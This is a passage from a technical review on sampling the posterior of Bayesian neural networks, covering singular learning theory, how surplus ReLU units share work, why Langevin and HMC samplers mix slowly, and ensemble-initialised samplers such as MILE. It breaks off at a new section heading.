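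The derivation also shows that the second term must have a minus sign, because a higher multiplicity means that more weights fit well, which lowers the free energy. Watanabe, Levine, Hirose and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) all give it a minus sign, but Wei and Lau give it a plus sign.

The table below gives the penalties for 1,000 observations. The last column includes the constant that the leading terms leave out, and is calculated assuming that the least-squares estimates equal the true values.

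| Model and truth | λ | m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | With the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight model, slope 1 | ½ | 1 | 3.45 | 4.54 |
| Two-weight model, slope 0 | ½ | 2 | 1.52 | 2.24 |
| Regular model, both weights 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

When the true slope is 1, the two-weight model has the same leading penalty as an ordinary regression with one weight, y = px + noise. BIC would give the two-weight model an extra penalty of 3.45, which shifts the odds against it by a factor of 32 at this sample size and by more with more data. The two models can compute the same functions, and if p has a standard normal prior, their free energies differ by 0.59 at any large n. This difference comes entirely from the different priors the models put on the slope.

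The induced prior on the slope gives the result for slope 0 without any algebraic geometry. Its density, K₀(|p|)/π, grows like log(1/|p|) as p approaches zero. The prior probability of a slope within a small distance δ of zero is therefore about

(2/π) δ (log(2/δ) + 0.42)

With n observations, the data determine the slope to within about 1/√n. Setting δ = 1/√n gives a probability of order (log n)/√n, whose negative logarithm is ½ log n − log log n, up to a constant. In function space, a multiplicity of 2 therefore means that the prior density has a logarithmic spike at the true function.

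Adding one more hidden unit removes the spike. The slope of y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x + noise has a Laplace prior with density ½ at zero, so when the true slope is 0 the coefficient is still ½ but m falls to 1. At n = 1,000 the penalty, including the constant, is 3.25. BIC would give 13.8 because it counts all four weights.

The free energy also determines how well the model predicts. The probability that the posterior predictive distribution gives to the next observation is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, one with that observation and one without it. The expected log loss on the next observation is therefore the expected rise in F from n to n + 1. Subtracting the loss that the true distribution itself would incur leaves the Bayes generalisation error, whose average is

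λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n)

plus smaller terms, in the form Hirose gives. At 1,000 observations this is 0.0005 nats for the two-weight model at slope 1, about 0.00036 at slope 0, and 0.001 for the regular model.

Networks trained in the ordinary way use a single weight setting, and their error follows a different formula. According to Wei and Lau, the error of the maximum-likelihood weights is also proportional to 1/n, but the constant comes from the maximum of a random process and can be much larger than λ. The same is true of the weights at the peak of the posterior. In regular models the difference vanishes as n grows.

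The two-weight model hardly shows this gap, because maximum likelihood fits only a slope and its error is 1/(2n). The network y = a tanh(bx) + noise shows it better when the true function is zero. For each value of b, fitting a to the noise improves the log likelihood by Z(b)²/2, where Z(b) is a standard normal variable. Maximum likelihood picks the b with the largest Z(b)², so its average error is the mean of that maximum divided by 2n, which exceeds 1/(2n). The posterior averages over b instead, and its error is 1/(2n) minus the multiplicity term.

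For larger networks, λ is never more than d/2 as long as the prior puts probability around some weight setting that computes the true function. Wei and Lau suggest reading 2λ as an effective number of parameters. The prior can undo the saving, however. Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, vanishes at exactly the degenerate settings, and with it λ is at least d/2. (It does not exist for the two-weight model, whose determinant is zero everywhere.)

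The exact learning coefficient is known for few networks. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found exact coefficients for networks without activations, but only upper bounds exist for many networks with one hidden layer. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies networks with polynomial activations. At functions whose weight settings are all "good" in a technical sense, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group, and m = 1. The two-weight model at slope 1 fits this pattern, since it has one rescaling symmetry and λ = (2 − 1)/2 = ½.

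*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) bounds the average free energy of a ReLU network fitted to data generated by a smaller ReLU network. If the inputs come from a bounded region, the coefficient of log n is at most half the smaller network's parameter count, however many surplus layers the fitted network has. For example, if the smaller network has five inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 36 weights and biases, so the coefficient is at most 18.

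### How surplus ReLU units share a job

The learning coefficient measures how much volume the good weights occupy, but not how the posterior is distributed within that volume. Kobialka, Rügamer, and colleagues derive this distribution for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and more hidden units than the true function needs.

The first step is to find every network of this kind that computes the true function. The output of a ReLU unit has a kink along the plane where its input is zero, and kinks along different planes cannot cancel. If no two true units share a plane, each unit in the larger network must therefore either be a copy of a true unit, with the same direction, or contribute nothing.

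The second step brings in the normal prior, which favours small weights. Among the settings that compute the true function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights divide each true unit among its copies. If the true unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, copy j has incoming weights √cⱼ u and outgoing weight √cⱼ v, where the shares cⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. Copy j then contributes a fraction cⱼ of the true unit's output and of its squared weights, so every division, whether 50:50 or 90:10, has the same likelihood and the same prior density.

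The posterior density of each split depends on the volume of parameter space around it. The p + 1 weights of copy j form a vector whose length is proportional to √cⱼ. The volume available for small sideways movements grows as the p-th power of that length, or cⱼ^(p/2). Converting from lengths to shares contributes another factor of cⱼ^(−1/2). The density of the shares is therefore proportional to the product of cⱼ^((p+1)/2 − 1) over the copies. This is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares of a whole, with every parameter equal to (p + 1)/2.

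For two copies and five inputs, each share follows a Beta(3, 3) distribution. Its mean is ½, its standard deviation is 0.19, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. The distribution does not depend on the number of observations or the prior variance, so more data do not narrow it. It narrows as the number of inputs grows. With one input, all splits are equally likely, and with 99 inputs the standard deviation falls to 0.05. With five inputs and eight copies, each share has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.066.

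The set of equivalent splits has zero volume, so the result of conditioning on it depends on how one approaches the set. Kobialka and colleagues derive two results. Spreading probability evenly over the surface itself gives Dirichlet parameters that are all ½, and for two copies the most lopsided splits are then the most likely. Shrinking a thin tube of constant width around the surface gives parameters of (p + 1)/2. The tube seems the better model of a real posterior, which always has some thickness.

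Rügamer checked the second answer by simulation. The data again came from a network with five inputs and five hidden units, but the fitted networks now had up to 40 hidden units. Each chain sampled the posterior starting from a separately trained network. For every sample, Rügamer matched each hidden unit to the true unit with the closest direction and computed the shares within each group. Their distribution agreed closely with the theory for groups of 2 to 14 copies.

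The average weights also agreed with the theory, which predicts that for two copies, each copy's weights are on average 0.69 times those of the true unit. The simulated averages moved closer to the predicted curve as the amount of data increased.

As a network gets wider, each hidden unit's weights shrink and the dependence between them weakens. Kobialka and colleagues compute this for a linear network that extends the two-weight model to M hidden units, whose products aⱼbⱼ sum to the slope. Given a slope of β, the covariance between aⱼ and bⱼ is β/M, and the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows. In a wide network, the posterior of a single weight can therefore look as if the data carried no information about it, even though the weights together determine the slope exactly.

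### Conditions and gaps

The Dirichlet result describes weights close to the settings with the smallest sum of squares, but the full posterior can extend beyond them. In the two-weight model, the settings with slope 1 and the smallest sum of squares are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the posterior stays spread along both branches of the hyperbola even with unlimited data.

Learning coefficients suggest a further difficulty, because each neighbourhood of good weights has its own coefficient and, as Levine explains, the neighbourhoods with the smallest one gain posterior probability as n grows. Take one true unit, one spare unit and p inputs. If the spare unit is idle because its outgoing weight is near zero, the data constrain that weight and p combinations of the working unit's weights, so the coefficient is (p + 1)/2. If the two units together reproduce the true unit, their directions must agree.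 A small angle θ between them changes the function only near the kink, so K is of order θ³, and angles up to about ε^(1/3) are acceptable in each of p − 1 directions. This gives a coefficient of p/2 + (p − 1)/3.

With five inputs the two values are 3 and 3.83, so with enough data the posterior should favour an idle spare over a shared job. Rügamer's simulations do not rule this out, because every chain started at a trained network, where the weight penalty had pulled the weights towards the smallest sum of squares. The simulations are good evidence about the posterior's shape around trained networks, but weaker evidence about the whole posterior. Whether the spare is idle or shares a job, some spread remains even with unlimited data.

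Watanabe's formulas describe the limit of large n. At 1,000 observations, the constant they omit was 0.7 for the two-weight model at slope 0, nearly half of the leading penalty. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* develops a version for finite samples. The simplest forms of Watanabe's formulas also assume realisability, meaning that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Without realisability, Watanabe needs the variance of the log likelihood ratio to be bounded by a multiple of its mean, which can fail when the model is singular.

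The theory also assumes that the weight space is bounded and that K is analytic. Normal priors violate the first assumption, although direct calculation gives the same answers in the two-weight model. ReLU units can violate the second because they have kinks. The theory describes the exact posterior, and Levine lists whether ordinary training by gradient descent selects solutions in the same way as an open problem.

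The largest gap concerns deeper networks. Rügamer notes that they have further redundancies between layers, which the Dirichlet result does not describe. Kobialka and colleagues prove an exact result for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. If all weights have prior variance τ², and two adjacent layers have d₁ and d₂ weights, the posterior means of the layers' summed squared weights differ by exactly τ²(d₁ − d₂). This holds at any sample size and does not require realisability, because rescaling either layer by the same factor has the same effect on the likelihood, so the difference depends only on the prior. In their experiments with four hidden layers, the posteriors of weights in the middle layers were close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were tightly concentrated.

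## Why sampling the weights takes so long

Theory can describe the posterior of a small network almost exactly, but a sampling chain may run for a very long time without reproducing that description. This is partly because the network is singular. The other causes are the number of weights, posterior peaks whose weights compute different functions, and the kinks in ReLU units, all of which can also slow sampling in regular models.

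### What any large model costs

Samplers slow down as the number of weights d grows, even when the posterior has a single round peak. From a good setting, most random directions lead to worse ones, and in high dimensions nearly all of them do, so a random-walk sampler has to make very small proposals. Gradients help. Langevin dynamics moves the weights a short way up the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise at every step:

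w ← w + (h/2) ∇ log p(w | D) + √h × (standard normal noise)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its path for many steps of size h before recording a sample.

The usual analysis takes the posterior to be d independent copies of one smooth distribution and does not involve singularity. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (Dinh, Ho and Nguyen, 2024) lists the resulting number of steps per fresh sample, which grows like d for the random walk, like d^(1/3) for Langevin proposals with an accept-or-reject test, and like d^(1/4) for HMC. For 10,000 weights, that is about 10,000, 22 and 10 steps, ignoring constant factors.

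Each gradient also requires a pass through all the data. Samplers can use a random subset at each step instead, but Johndrow, Pillai and Smith, cited by Papamarkou and colleagues, concluded that this cannot greatly speed up convergence and sometimes makes the result inexact. Samplers move slowly even in tiny networks. When Papamarkou and colleagues fitted a network with 27 weights to medical data, 100,000 random-walk steps gave about as much information as 93 independent draws.

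### Crossing between separate branches

In the two-weight model y = abx + noise, the equivalent settings lie on two branches. With a least-squares slope of exactly 1, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

U(a, b) = (n/2)(ab − 1)² + (a² + b²)/2

A continuous path from the positive branch to the negative one must pass through ab = 0, where the network computes a flat line and the first term equals n/2. Among these crossing points, U is lowest at the origin. With 100 observations, U is 50 at the origin and about 1 at the two peaks, so the barrier is 49 log units high. The posterior density at the origin is about 5 × 10⁻²² of the density at a peak.

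A sampler that moves by small steps crosses only if the noise happens to push it all the way up. The Eyring–Kramers law, which chemists developed for reaction rates, gives the average wait. For the Langevin dynamics above it is approximately

(4π/|μ|) × √(|det H₀| / det H₁) × exp(ΔU)

where ΔU is the height of the barrier, H₀ and H₁ are the matrices of second derivatives of U at the crossing point and at the peak, and μ is the negative eigenvalue of H₀. With 100 observations, μ is −99 and the two determinants are −9,999 and 396. The table converts the wait into steps of size 0.001.

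| Observations | Barrier (log units) | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.05 | 130,000 |
| 30 | 14.0 | 1.5 billion |
| 100 | 49.0 | about 10²⁴ |

A computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 million years for the last row. The time grows exponentially with n because each observation makes the flat line less plausible. Adding data therefore makes it harder to sample both branches, even though it determines the slope more precisely.

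This barrier exists because the model is non-identifiable, but adding more non-identifiability can remove it. Give the network a second hidden unit, so that y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x + noise, and consider the settings

a₁ = b₁ = cos θ, a₂ = b₂ = sin θ

The slope is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every angle θ, and the sum of squared weights is always 2. Turning θ from 0 to π takes the first unit from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second unit starts and ends at zero. The likelihood and the prior are constant along this path, so the sampler has no barrier to cross. With 100 observations and a step size of 0.001, a Langevin chain takes several thousand steps for its angle to become nearly independent of the starting angle, compared with 10²⁴ steps to change branch.

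ReLU networks are less accommodating. A surplus unit can share a true unit's job in any proportion, but Rügamer proves that to take up a different true unit's job it must first pass through a setting where its share is zero. The barrier there is low, but the opening is narrow. With five inputs, the share follows the Beta(3, 3) distribution derived earlier and falls below 1% only about once in 100,000 draws. With 99 inputs, the probability is below 10⁻⁷⁰. This bottleneck comes from dimension, since it tightens with the number of inputs and not with the amount of data. (The full posterior offers another way round, in which the spare unit has an outgoing weight near zero and can turn freely.)

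Networks at different peaks can also compute different functions, and missing one of those peaks then changes the predictions. Wiese and colleagues describe a network too small for its task whose posterior keeps three modes even after they allow for symmetry. Depth may create further traps. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) reports that the posterior becomes metastable beyond about five hidden layers, meaning that a sampler can stay for a long time in a state that does not reflect its long-run distribution. This appeared in a check of a theory of network predictions against Langevin and HMC samples, and the theory was least accurate when depth and data set size were both large. Removing every symmetry would not remove these traps, because they come from non-convexity.

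### Moving along a connected valley

When the best weight settings form one connected set, the sampler has no barrier to cross, but it still has to diffuse along the whole set. Gong, He and Shen (2025) prove in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* how long this takes as the data accumulate. They consider a density proportional to exp(−V/τ), where V is a fixed loss and τ is a temperature. For a posterior, V is the average loss per observation and τ is 1/n, so more data mean a lower temperature.

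Their result concerns the Poincaré constant ρ, the largest number for which every smooth function g of the weights satisfies

variance of g ≤ (1/ρ) × average of |∇g|²

A small ρ means some function varies a lot across the distribution but changes only in places the sampler rarely visits. In the two-weight model, for example, a function could equal 1 on the positive branch and −1 on the negative one. Its variance is 1, but its gradient is nonzero only near ab = 0, where there is almost no probability, so ρ is tiny. Langevin dynamics at temperature τ takes time proportional to 1/(τρ) to converge.

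| Best settings | Poincaré constant | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|
| A single point with curvature in every direction | Grows like 1/τ | Constant |
| A connected smooth surface | Bounded below by a constant | Grows at most like 1/τ |
| Two or more separate regions | Exponentially small in 1/τ | Grows exponentially in 1/τ |

The middle row comes from Gong and colleagues. In this formulation, the largest stable step does not depend on n, so the number of steps is proportional to the time. Sampling a connected valley therefore takes a number of steps that grows at worst in proportion to n, while sampling an isolated peak takes a roughly constant number. Flat directions slow a sampler down, but far less than separate branches do.

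The proof first shows that only a thin tube around the best settings matters, with a radius proportional to √τ. Outside it, the gradient is strong enough to pull the process back quickly. Inside it, V rises above its minimum by at most a constant times τ, so the density differs from a uniform one by at most a constant factor. This reduces the question to how fast a plain random walk spreads through the tube.

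A thin tube around a surface S is almost a product of S and a small ball of sideways directions. The walk fills the ball almost at once, so its speed depends on how fast it spreads over S. The measure of this speed is λ₁(S), the first nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which extends the ordinary second derivative to curved surfaces. On a circle of radius R, λ₁ is 1/R², so doubling the radius makes the walk take four times as long. Gong and colleagues conclude that ρ is at least a constant times λ₁(S) if τ is small enough.

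For example, if the two-unit network's weight penalty grew in proportion to the data, the best settings would be the circle traced out by θ, with a radius just under √2 and λ₁ just over ½. More data would narrow the tube around this circle but would not change the circle's length.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Near the best settings, the squared length of the gradient must be at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which V exceeds its minimum. This Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition prevents the sides of the valley from being too flat. Any other point with zero gradient must be a local maximum, although saddle points with a downhill direction are allowed if the best settings are already known to be connected. V must also grow fast enough far from the best settings. Gong and colleagues prove that the best settings then form a single bounded smooth surface without edges.

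The two-weight model at true slope 1 fails these assumptions because it has two separate, unbounded branches. At true slope 0, the branches meet at the origin and V is a²b²/2. The squared gradient divided by V is then 2(a² + b²), which falls to zero at the origin, so no fixed positive multiple of V bounds the squared gradient from below there. The two axes also do not form a smooth surface where they cross. The theorem therefore does not cover the crossing point, but this does not make the crossing slow. The posterior density is highest at the origin, so a chain can turn from one axis to the other without crossing a barrier. Rügamer's sets of shared jobs also fall outside the theorem, because they have edges where a share reaches zero.

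The guarantee is also weak for large networks. Its constant contains the factor exp(−16LM/ν²), where L bounds the curvature of V near the best settings, M bounds the sum of the d second derivatives of V, one for each weight, and ν is the multiple in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. M usually grows with d, so the guaranteed speed can fall exponentially with d. The theorem is good evidence about how sampling time depends on the amount of data, but it gives very little information about the actual time for a network with a million weights.

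### Steps that overshoot

A computer must simulate Langevin dynamics in finite steps, and these steps can fail badly on a neural network. Multiplying layers together makes the loss a polynomial of high degree. The two-weight model's loss has degree four, so its gradient grows like the cube of the weights.

Suppose there are 100 observations, the step size is 0.001 and the chain is at a = b = z. Without the noise, one step moves z to

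1.0495z − 0.05z³

Near z = 1 the step is a small correction. From z = 6.4 it lands at −6.4, and from any larger z it lands further from the origin than it started. A chain that starts at z = 7 moves to −9.8, 37, about −2,460, and then about 7 × 10⁸. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.03 per step, which is too small to bring the chain back.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, collect several negative results on discretised Langevin dynamics. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that the dynamics fail to converge for certain densities whose logarithm is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. Mattingly and co-workers gave examples in 2002 that diverge at any step size. Hutzenthaler and co-workers proved in 2011 that the method diverges whenever the gradient of the log density grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that the loss of a linear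 network with N layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when the network has two or more layers. The standard guarantees for Langevin sampling with subsets of the data therefore do not apply to these networks, because they assume a gradient that grows at most linearly, or something close to it.

A loss that grows fast far from the best settings is enough to cause these failures, though Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute them to degeneracy. For example, the model y = (w + w³)x + noise is regular, because the derivative of w + w³ is at least 1 everywhere. But its loss has degree six in w, so its Langevin steps diverge in the same way when w is large enough. Depth tends to produce both fast growth and singularity, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

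The divergence theorems describe long-run behavior, and in the two-weight model divergence would take a very long time to appear. At a = b = 6.4 the log posterior is about 80,000 units below its peak, so a chain that starts near the peak will not reach that point in any practical run. The risks are bad starting points and steps that are too large. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that Langevin samplers recover useful local information from networks with up to about 100 million weights, and they describe explaining why as an open theoretical problem.

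Singularity does cause a related problem within the region where the chain normally moves. Across the ridge at a setting (a, b), the curvature of U is about n(a² + b²), and a Langevin step damps small deviations only if

h × n(a² + b²) < 4

With 100 observations and a slope of 1, the largest stable step is 0.02 at (1, 1), 0.0094 at (2, ½) and 0.0025 at (4, ¼). With a step size of 0.01, about 13% of the posterior lies where each step enlarges deviations from the valley. A smaller step is stable over more of the valley but slows movement along it. The largest stable step also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so at 10,000 observations a step of 0.001 is unstable even at (1, 1).

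### Kinks in ReLU networks

HMC suffers less from slow diffusion because its particle travels a long way between samples, but this requires accurate paths. The particle has energy H = U(q) + |p|²/2, where q is its position in weight space and p is its momentum. An exact path keeps H constant. HMC approximates this path with the leapfrog method, which updates the momentum for half a step, moves the position for a full step, and updates the momentum for another half step. HMC accepts the end of the path with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in energy that the approximation causes, and otherwise repeats the old sample.

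If U is smooth, one leapfrog step of size h has an energy error of order h³, and a path of fixed length has an error of order h². Dinh and colleagues show that this fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit switches on or off when its input passes through zero, and the gradient of U then jumps. If a path meets such a kink at time t after the start of a step, the energy error is

p · (∇U⁺ − ∇U⁻) × (h/2 − t)

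plus terms of order h², where ∇U⁻ and ∇U⁺ are the gradients just before and just after the kink. This error is of order h unless the path meets the kink almost exactly halfway through the step.

For example, take U(q) = |q|, whose gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose the step size h is 0.1 and the particle moves at speed 1, reaching zero at time 0.03. It starts at −0.03 and ends at 0.07. Its momentum has the same size before and after the step, so the energy changes by 0.04, as the formula gives. If the step were ten times smaller, with the kink at the same relative position, the error would be ten times smaller, whereas in a smooth model it would typically be a thousand times smaller.

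In a network with one hidden layer, each pair of a hidden unit and an observation creates a kink along the surface in weight space where that unit switches on or off for that observation. With 50 units and 100 observations, there are 5,000 such surfaces. Dinh and colleagues prove that leapfrog HMC still samples from the correct distribution, whatever derivative the software assigns to a ReLU at zero. The kinks only cause more rejections.

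Dinh and colleagues also work out how to tune HMC when the posterior consists of d independent, identical components with kinks. The step size has to shrink like d^(−1/2), compared with d^(−1/4) for a smooth posterior, and the computation per sample grows like d^(3/2) instead of d^(5/4). With 10,000 weights, this difference in scaling is a factor of ten. The best acceptance rate falls from 0.651 to about 0.45. A real network's posterior does not have independent components, and Dinh and colleagues do not know how the number of kinks that a path meets grows with the size of the network.

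The experiments support the claim about the amount of computation needed better than they support the figure of 0.45. On 100 synthetic data points, a network with 50 sigmoid units (a smooth S-shaped activation) was more than four times as efficient as its ReLU counterparts at an acceptance rate of about 0.75. The acceptance rates that gave the highest measured efficiency were 0.755 for sigmoid units and 0.65 for ReLU. On a task of predicting people's ages from photographs, they were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80.

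Averaged over the settings tried on the photographs, HMC accepted 55% of proposals for the sigmoid network and 22% for the ReLU network, with mean squared test errors of 0.055 and 0.115. At each network's best acceptance rate, the errors were 0.054 for sigmoid and 0.053 for ReLU. The kinks in the ReLU network therefore meant that good samples took more computation, but they didn't make the predictions worse once the sampler was well tuned. Kinks are separate from singularity, since a sigmoid network has the same permutation symmetry as a ReLU network.

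### Whether a chain stays with one ordering of the units

Rügamer argues that, under certain assumptions, a single chain almost surely stays in the region of weight space that corresponds to one ordering of the hidden units. If so, running the chain longer would not make it visit the other regions.

The argument relies on a theorem about training from *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025), which concerns update rules with two properties. First, relabelling the units before an update has the same effect as relabelling them afterwards. Second, two networks whose weights are a distance D apart receive updates that differ by at most KD, for some constant K.

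Swapping units i and j gives a copy of the network at distance √2 |wᵢ − wⱼ| from the original, where wᵢ contains all the weights of unit i. The distance between the two networks' updates is √2 |Uᵢ − Uⱼ|, where Uᵢ is the update to unit i. So |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| is at most K|wᵢ − wⱼ|, and one step of size η multiplies the distance between the two units by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK. Units that start with different weights therefore never merge if η is below 1/K, and units that start with identical weights stay identical at any step size.

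Rügamer assumes that a sampler's update has the same two properties. This assumption fits noiseless gradient descent, but a Langevin step adds separate noise to each unit. Two units with identical weights would therefore separate at once, which the inequality rules out. The proof requires relabelling to leave each individual update unchanged, but with noise, relabelling only leaves the probabilities of the possible updates unchanged.

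Even without noise, the theorem would not keep a chain in one region. Yang and colleagues prove that units cannot merge, but units can trade places without merging. If each unit had a single weight, two units would have to collide before they could swap. A real unit has several weights, so two units can go round each other. A chain can also cross a boundary that has zero volume. For example, the line a = 0 has zero area in the plane, and a chain crosses it every time a changes sign. The zero volume of the boundaries between regions therefore does not show, as Rügamer argues it does, that a chain almost surely never reaches them.

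The regions all have equal posterior probability, so a chain whose long-run distribution is the posterior must eventually spend equal time in each. Crossing between regions may take impractically long, as it does in the two-weight model with 100 observations. With 10 observations, a chain on the same model crosses after about 130,000 steps on average.

Rügamer's account of surplus units also seems to conflict with the claim. A chain that explores how two copies of a true unit divide its contribution will move from a 70:30 split to a 30:70 split, and these two settings differ only in the order of the copies.

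The remaining evidence comes from finite runs. Rügamer ran the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of HMC that chooses its own path lengths, on the simulated ReLU networks described earlier. Each chain produced 1,000 samples, taken ten iterations apart. For each sample, Rügamer matched every hidden unit to the most similar unit in the previous sample and counted a switch whenever the matching changed. The expected number of switches was below one per chain, and Langevin chains gave similar results. Rügamer acknowledges that the No-U-Turn sampler does not satisfy the assumptions and treats these runs as a sign that the result may hold more widely.

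However, the count misses switches in which two units trade places gradually, because each unit still looks most like its own previous version at every sample and the matching never changes. Comparing each sample with a fixed reference, such as the first sample, would detect such an exchange. The count therefore shows that sudden swaps were rare, but it is weaker evidence that the chains never changed region. Rügamer's caption and main text also contradict each other on whether switches become more or less common with more data.

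On smaller networks, chains can switch between modes, at least between the symmetric ones that come from changing signs. Papamarkou and colleagues ran chains of 110,000 iterations on networks with 9 to 29 weights. On the smallest network, the same weight settled near 8 in one random-walk chain and near −8 in another, and stayed there for the whole run. On a network with 29 weights, two other random-walk chains moved to a seemingly symmetric mode about halfway through, and HMC chains also switched between symmetric regions. Papamarkou and colleagues regard this switching as wasted computation, because the chain visits equivalent copies of the same solution.

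Whether a chain stays confined to one mode depends on how long it runs, as well as on the model, the data and the sampler. Because a longer chain does not reliably visit more modes, Wiese and colleagues plan their sampling around the number of independent chains rather than the number of samples in each.

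## Running a weight sampler and checking its output

Researchers now tend to sample weights with several short chains instead of one long one. They train the network several times in the ordinary way and start a chain at each set of trained weights. This has given good predictions on networks with hundreds of weights and with millions. It is harder to tell whether a particular run has worked, because statisticians designed the standard checks for models whose parameters the data can determine.

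### Starting from trained networks

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train several copies of the network from different random starts.
2. Start one chain at each trained network, leaving the prior as it was.
3. Run a short warm-up, in which the software tunes the step size, and discard its samples.
4. Continue sampling and save the weights of each sample.
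5. For a new input, compute the forecast of every saved network and average the forecasts over all the chains.

If every chain kept only its starting point, the result would be a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Deep ensembles are a strong baseline for uncertainty estimates, and the sampling in steps 3 and 4 adds the uncertainty around each trained network.

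Chains that start at random weights often fail. Sommer and colleagues ran the No-U-Turn sampler from random starts on small regression problems and counted the chains that predicted better than a linear model. With one hidden layer of 8 tanh units, every chain did. With three hidden layers of 32 units, no ReLU chain beat the linear model on at least two of the four data sets, and only 31% and 39% of the tanh chains did. The failed chains got stuck near their starting points almost immediately.

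An untrained network can be a poor starting point for the sampler for two reasons. First, a ReLU unit can output zero for every training input. The likelihood then has no gradient with respect to that unit's weights, so the data don't push the sampler to switch the unit back on. Second, if every weight has variance 1, a layer of 32 ReLU units multiplies the typical size of its input by about 4, so the outputs of a deep network start far from the data. Training the network before sampling removes both problems.

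Sommer and colleagues then tested the full procedure on networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. The warm-up took 100 steps, compared with 10,000 for the best chains from random starts. The table gives the log pointwise predictive density (LPPD), the average log probability the combined forecast assigned to held-out outcomes. A higher LPPD is better.

| Data set | One trained network | Deep ensemble | Chains, 10 samples | Chains, 1,000 samples |
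|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Bikesharing | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concrete | −0.99 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Energy | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 2.06 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −1.05 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| Yacht | 1.74 | 2.55 | 2.97 | 3.08 |

On the airfoil data, the chains' gain of 0.39 over the deep ensemble means that they gave a typical held-out outcome about 48% more probability density. Most of the gain came from the first ten samples, but short runs can still predict poorly. On the concrete data, the root-mean-square error with 100 samples was 0.70, more than twice the ensemble's 0.32, and it fell to 0.31 only with 1,000 samples.

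The improvement comes from averaging. In the experiments with tanh units, a single random posterior sample had an error of 0.250 on the airfoil data, about the same as one trained network (0.252). The average over all samples had an error of 0.182. That comparison used only the chains that beat the linear model. A random forest did better than the sampled networks on two of the six data sets, bikesharing and protein. These results are good evidence that sampling improves a given network, but a neural network may not be the best model for a small table of data.

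### The step size and its bias

Many samplers for large networks skip the accept-or-reject test, so their samples have an error that grows with the step size. In the two-weight model with 100 observations, the curvature across the valley near (1, 1) is about 200. A Langevin chain with step size h overstates the variance of the slope there by a factor of about 1/(1 − 50h). The factor is 1.05 for h = 0.001 and 2 for h = 0.01, and the chain becomes unstable at h = 0.02.

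Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this bias usually matters less than a bad starting point or too few samples. They add that an accept-or-reject test on a large network rejects so many proposals that the remaining error gets worse. Their argument requires a small enough step. In the two-weight model, making the step ten times larger raises the error in the variance from 5% to 100%.

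### Sampling at constant speed

Langevin steps get longer where the posterior is steeper. This is why the two-weight chain that started at a = b = 7 flew off to infinity. Microcanonical Langevin sampling, which Jakob Robnik and Uroš Seljak developed, avoids the problem by fixing the speed. The sampler keeps a position w and a direction u, which is a vector of length 1, and follows the equations

dw = u dt

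du = −(I − uuᵀ) ∇U(w)/(d − 1) dt + random turning

Here U is the negative log posterior and d is the number of weights, which must be at least 2. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the gradient's component along u, so the gradient changes the particle's direction but not its speed.

These equations sample the posterior because a cloud of particles that starts out distributed like the posterior stays that way as it moves. The particles' directions lie on a sphere of dimension d − 1, and a force F that turns the particles towards its own direction raises the log density of the cloud at the rate (d − 1) u · F. With F = −∇U/(d − 1), this rate is −u · ∇U, which is also the rate at which the log posterior density rises along a particle's path. The random turning spreads the directions evenly and does not change the distribution of positions, whatever its strength.

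Each simulated step moves the weights by exactly the step size h. In the two-weight model, a chain that starts at a = b = 7 with h = 0.02 reaches the valley after about 420 steps and cannot jump past it on the way. Errors remain in the valley because the simulation approximates a curved path with straight segments. An exact path conserves a form of energy, so the usual tuning rule picks the largest step size that keeps the variance of the energy error, divided by the number of weights, below a set value.

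In 2025, Sommer and co-workers combined this sampler with ensemble starts and called the method MILE. MILE needs the gradient over the whole data set at every step, while its 2026 successor, pSMILE, uses random subsets. Noise from the subsets acts like extra random turning. In a real network, this noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which biases the samples. pSMILE rescales the weights to even out the noise, because noise that is equally strong in every direction does no harm.

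Paulin and co-workers used a different approach in SMS-UBU, a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum. It runs through subsets of the data in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using subsets.

### Removing the symmetries first

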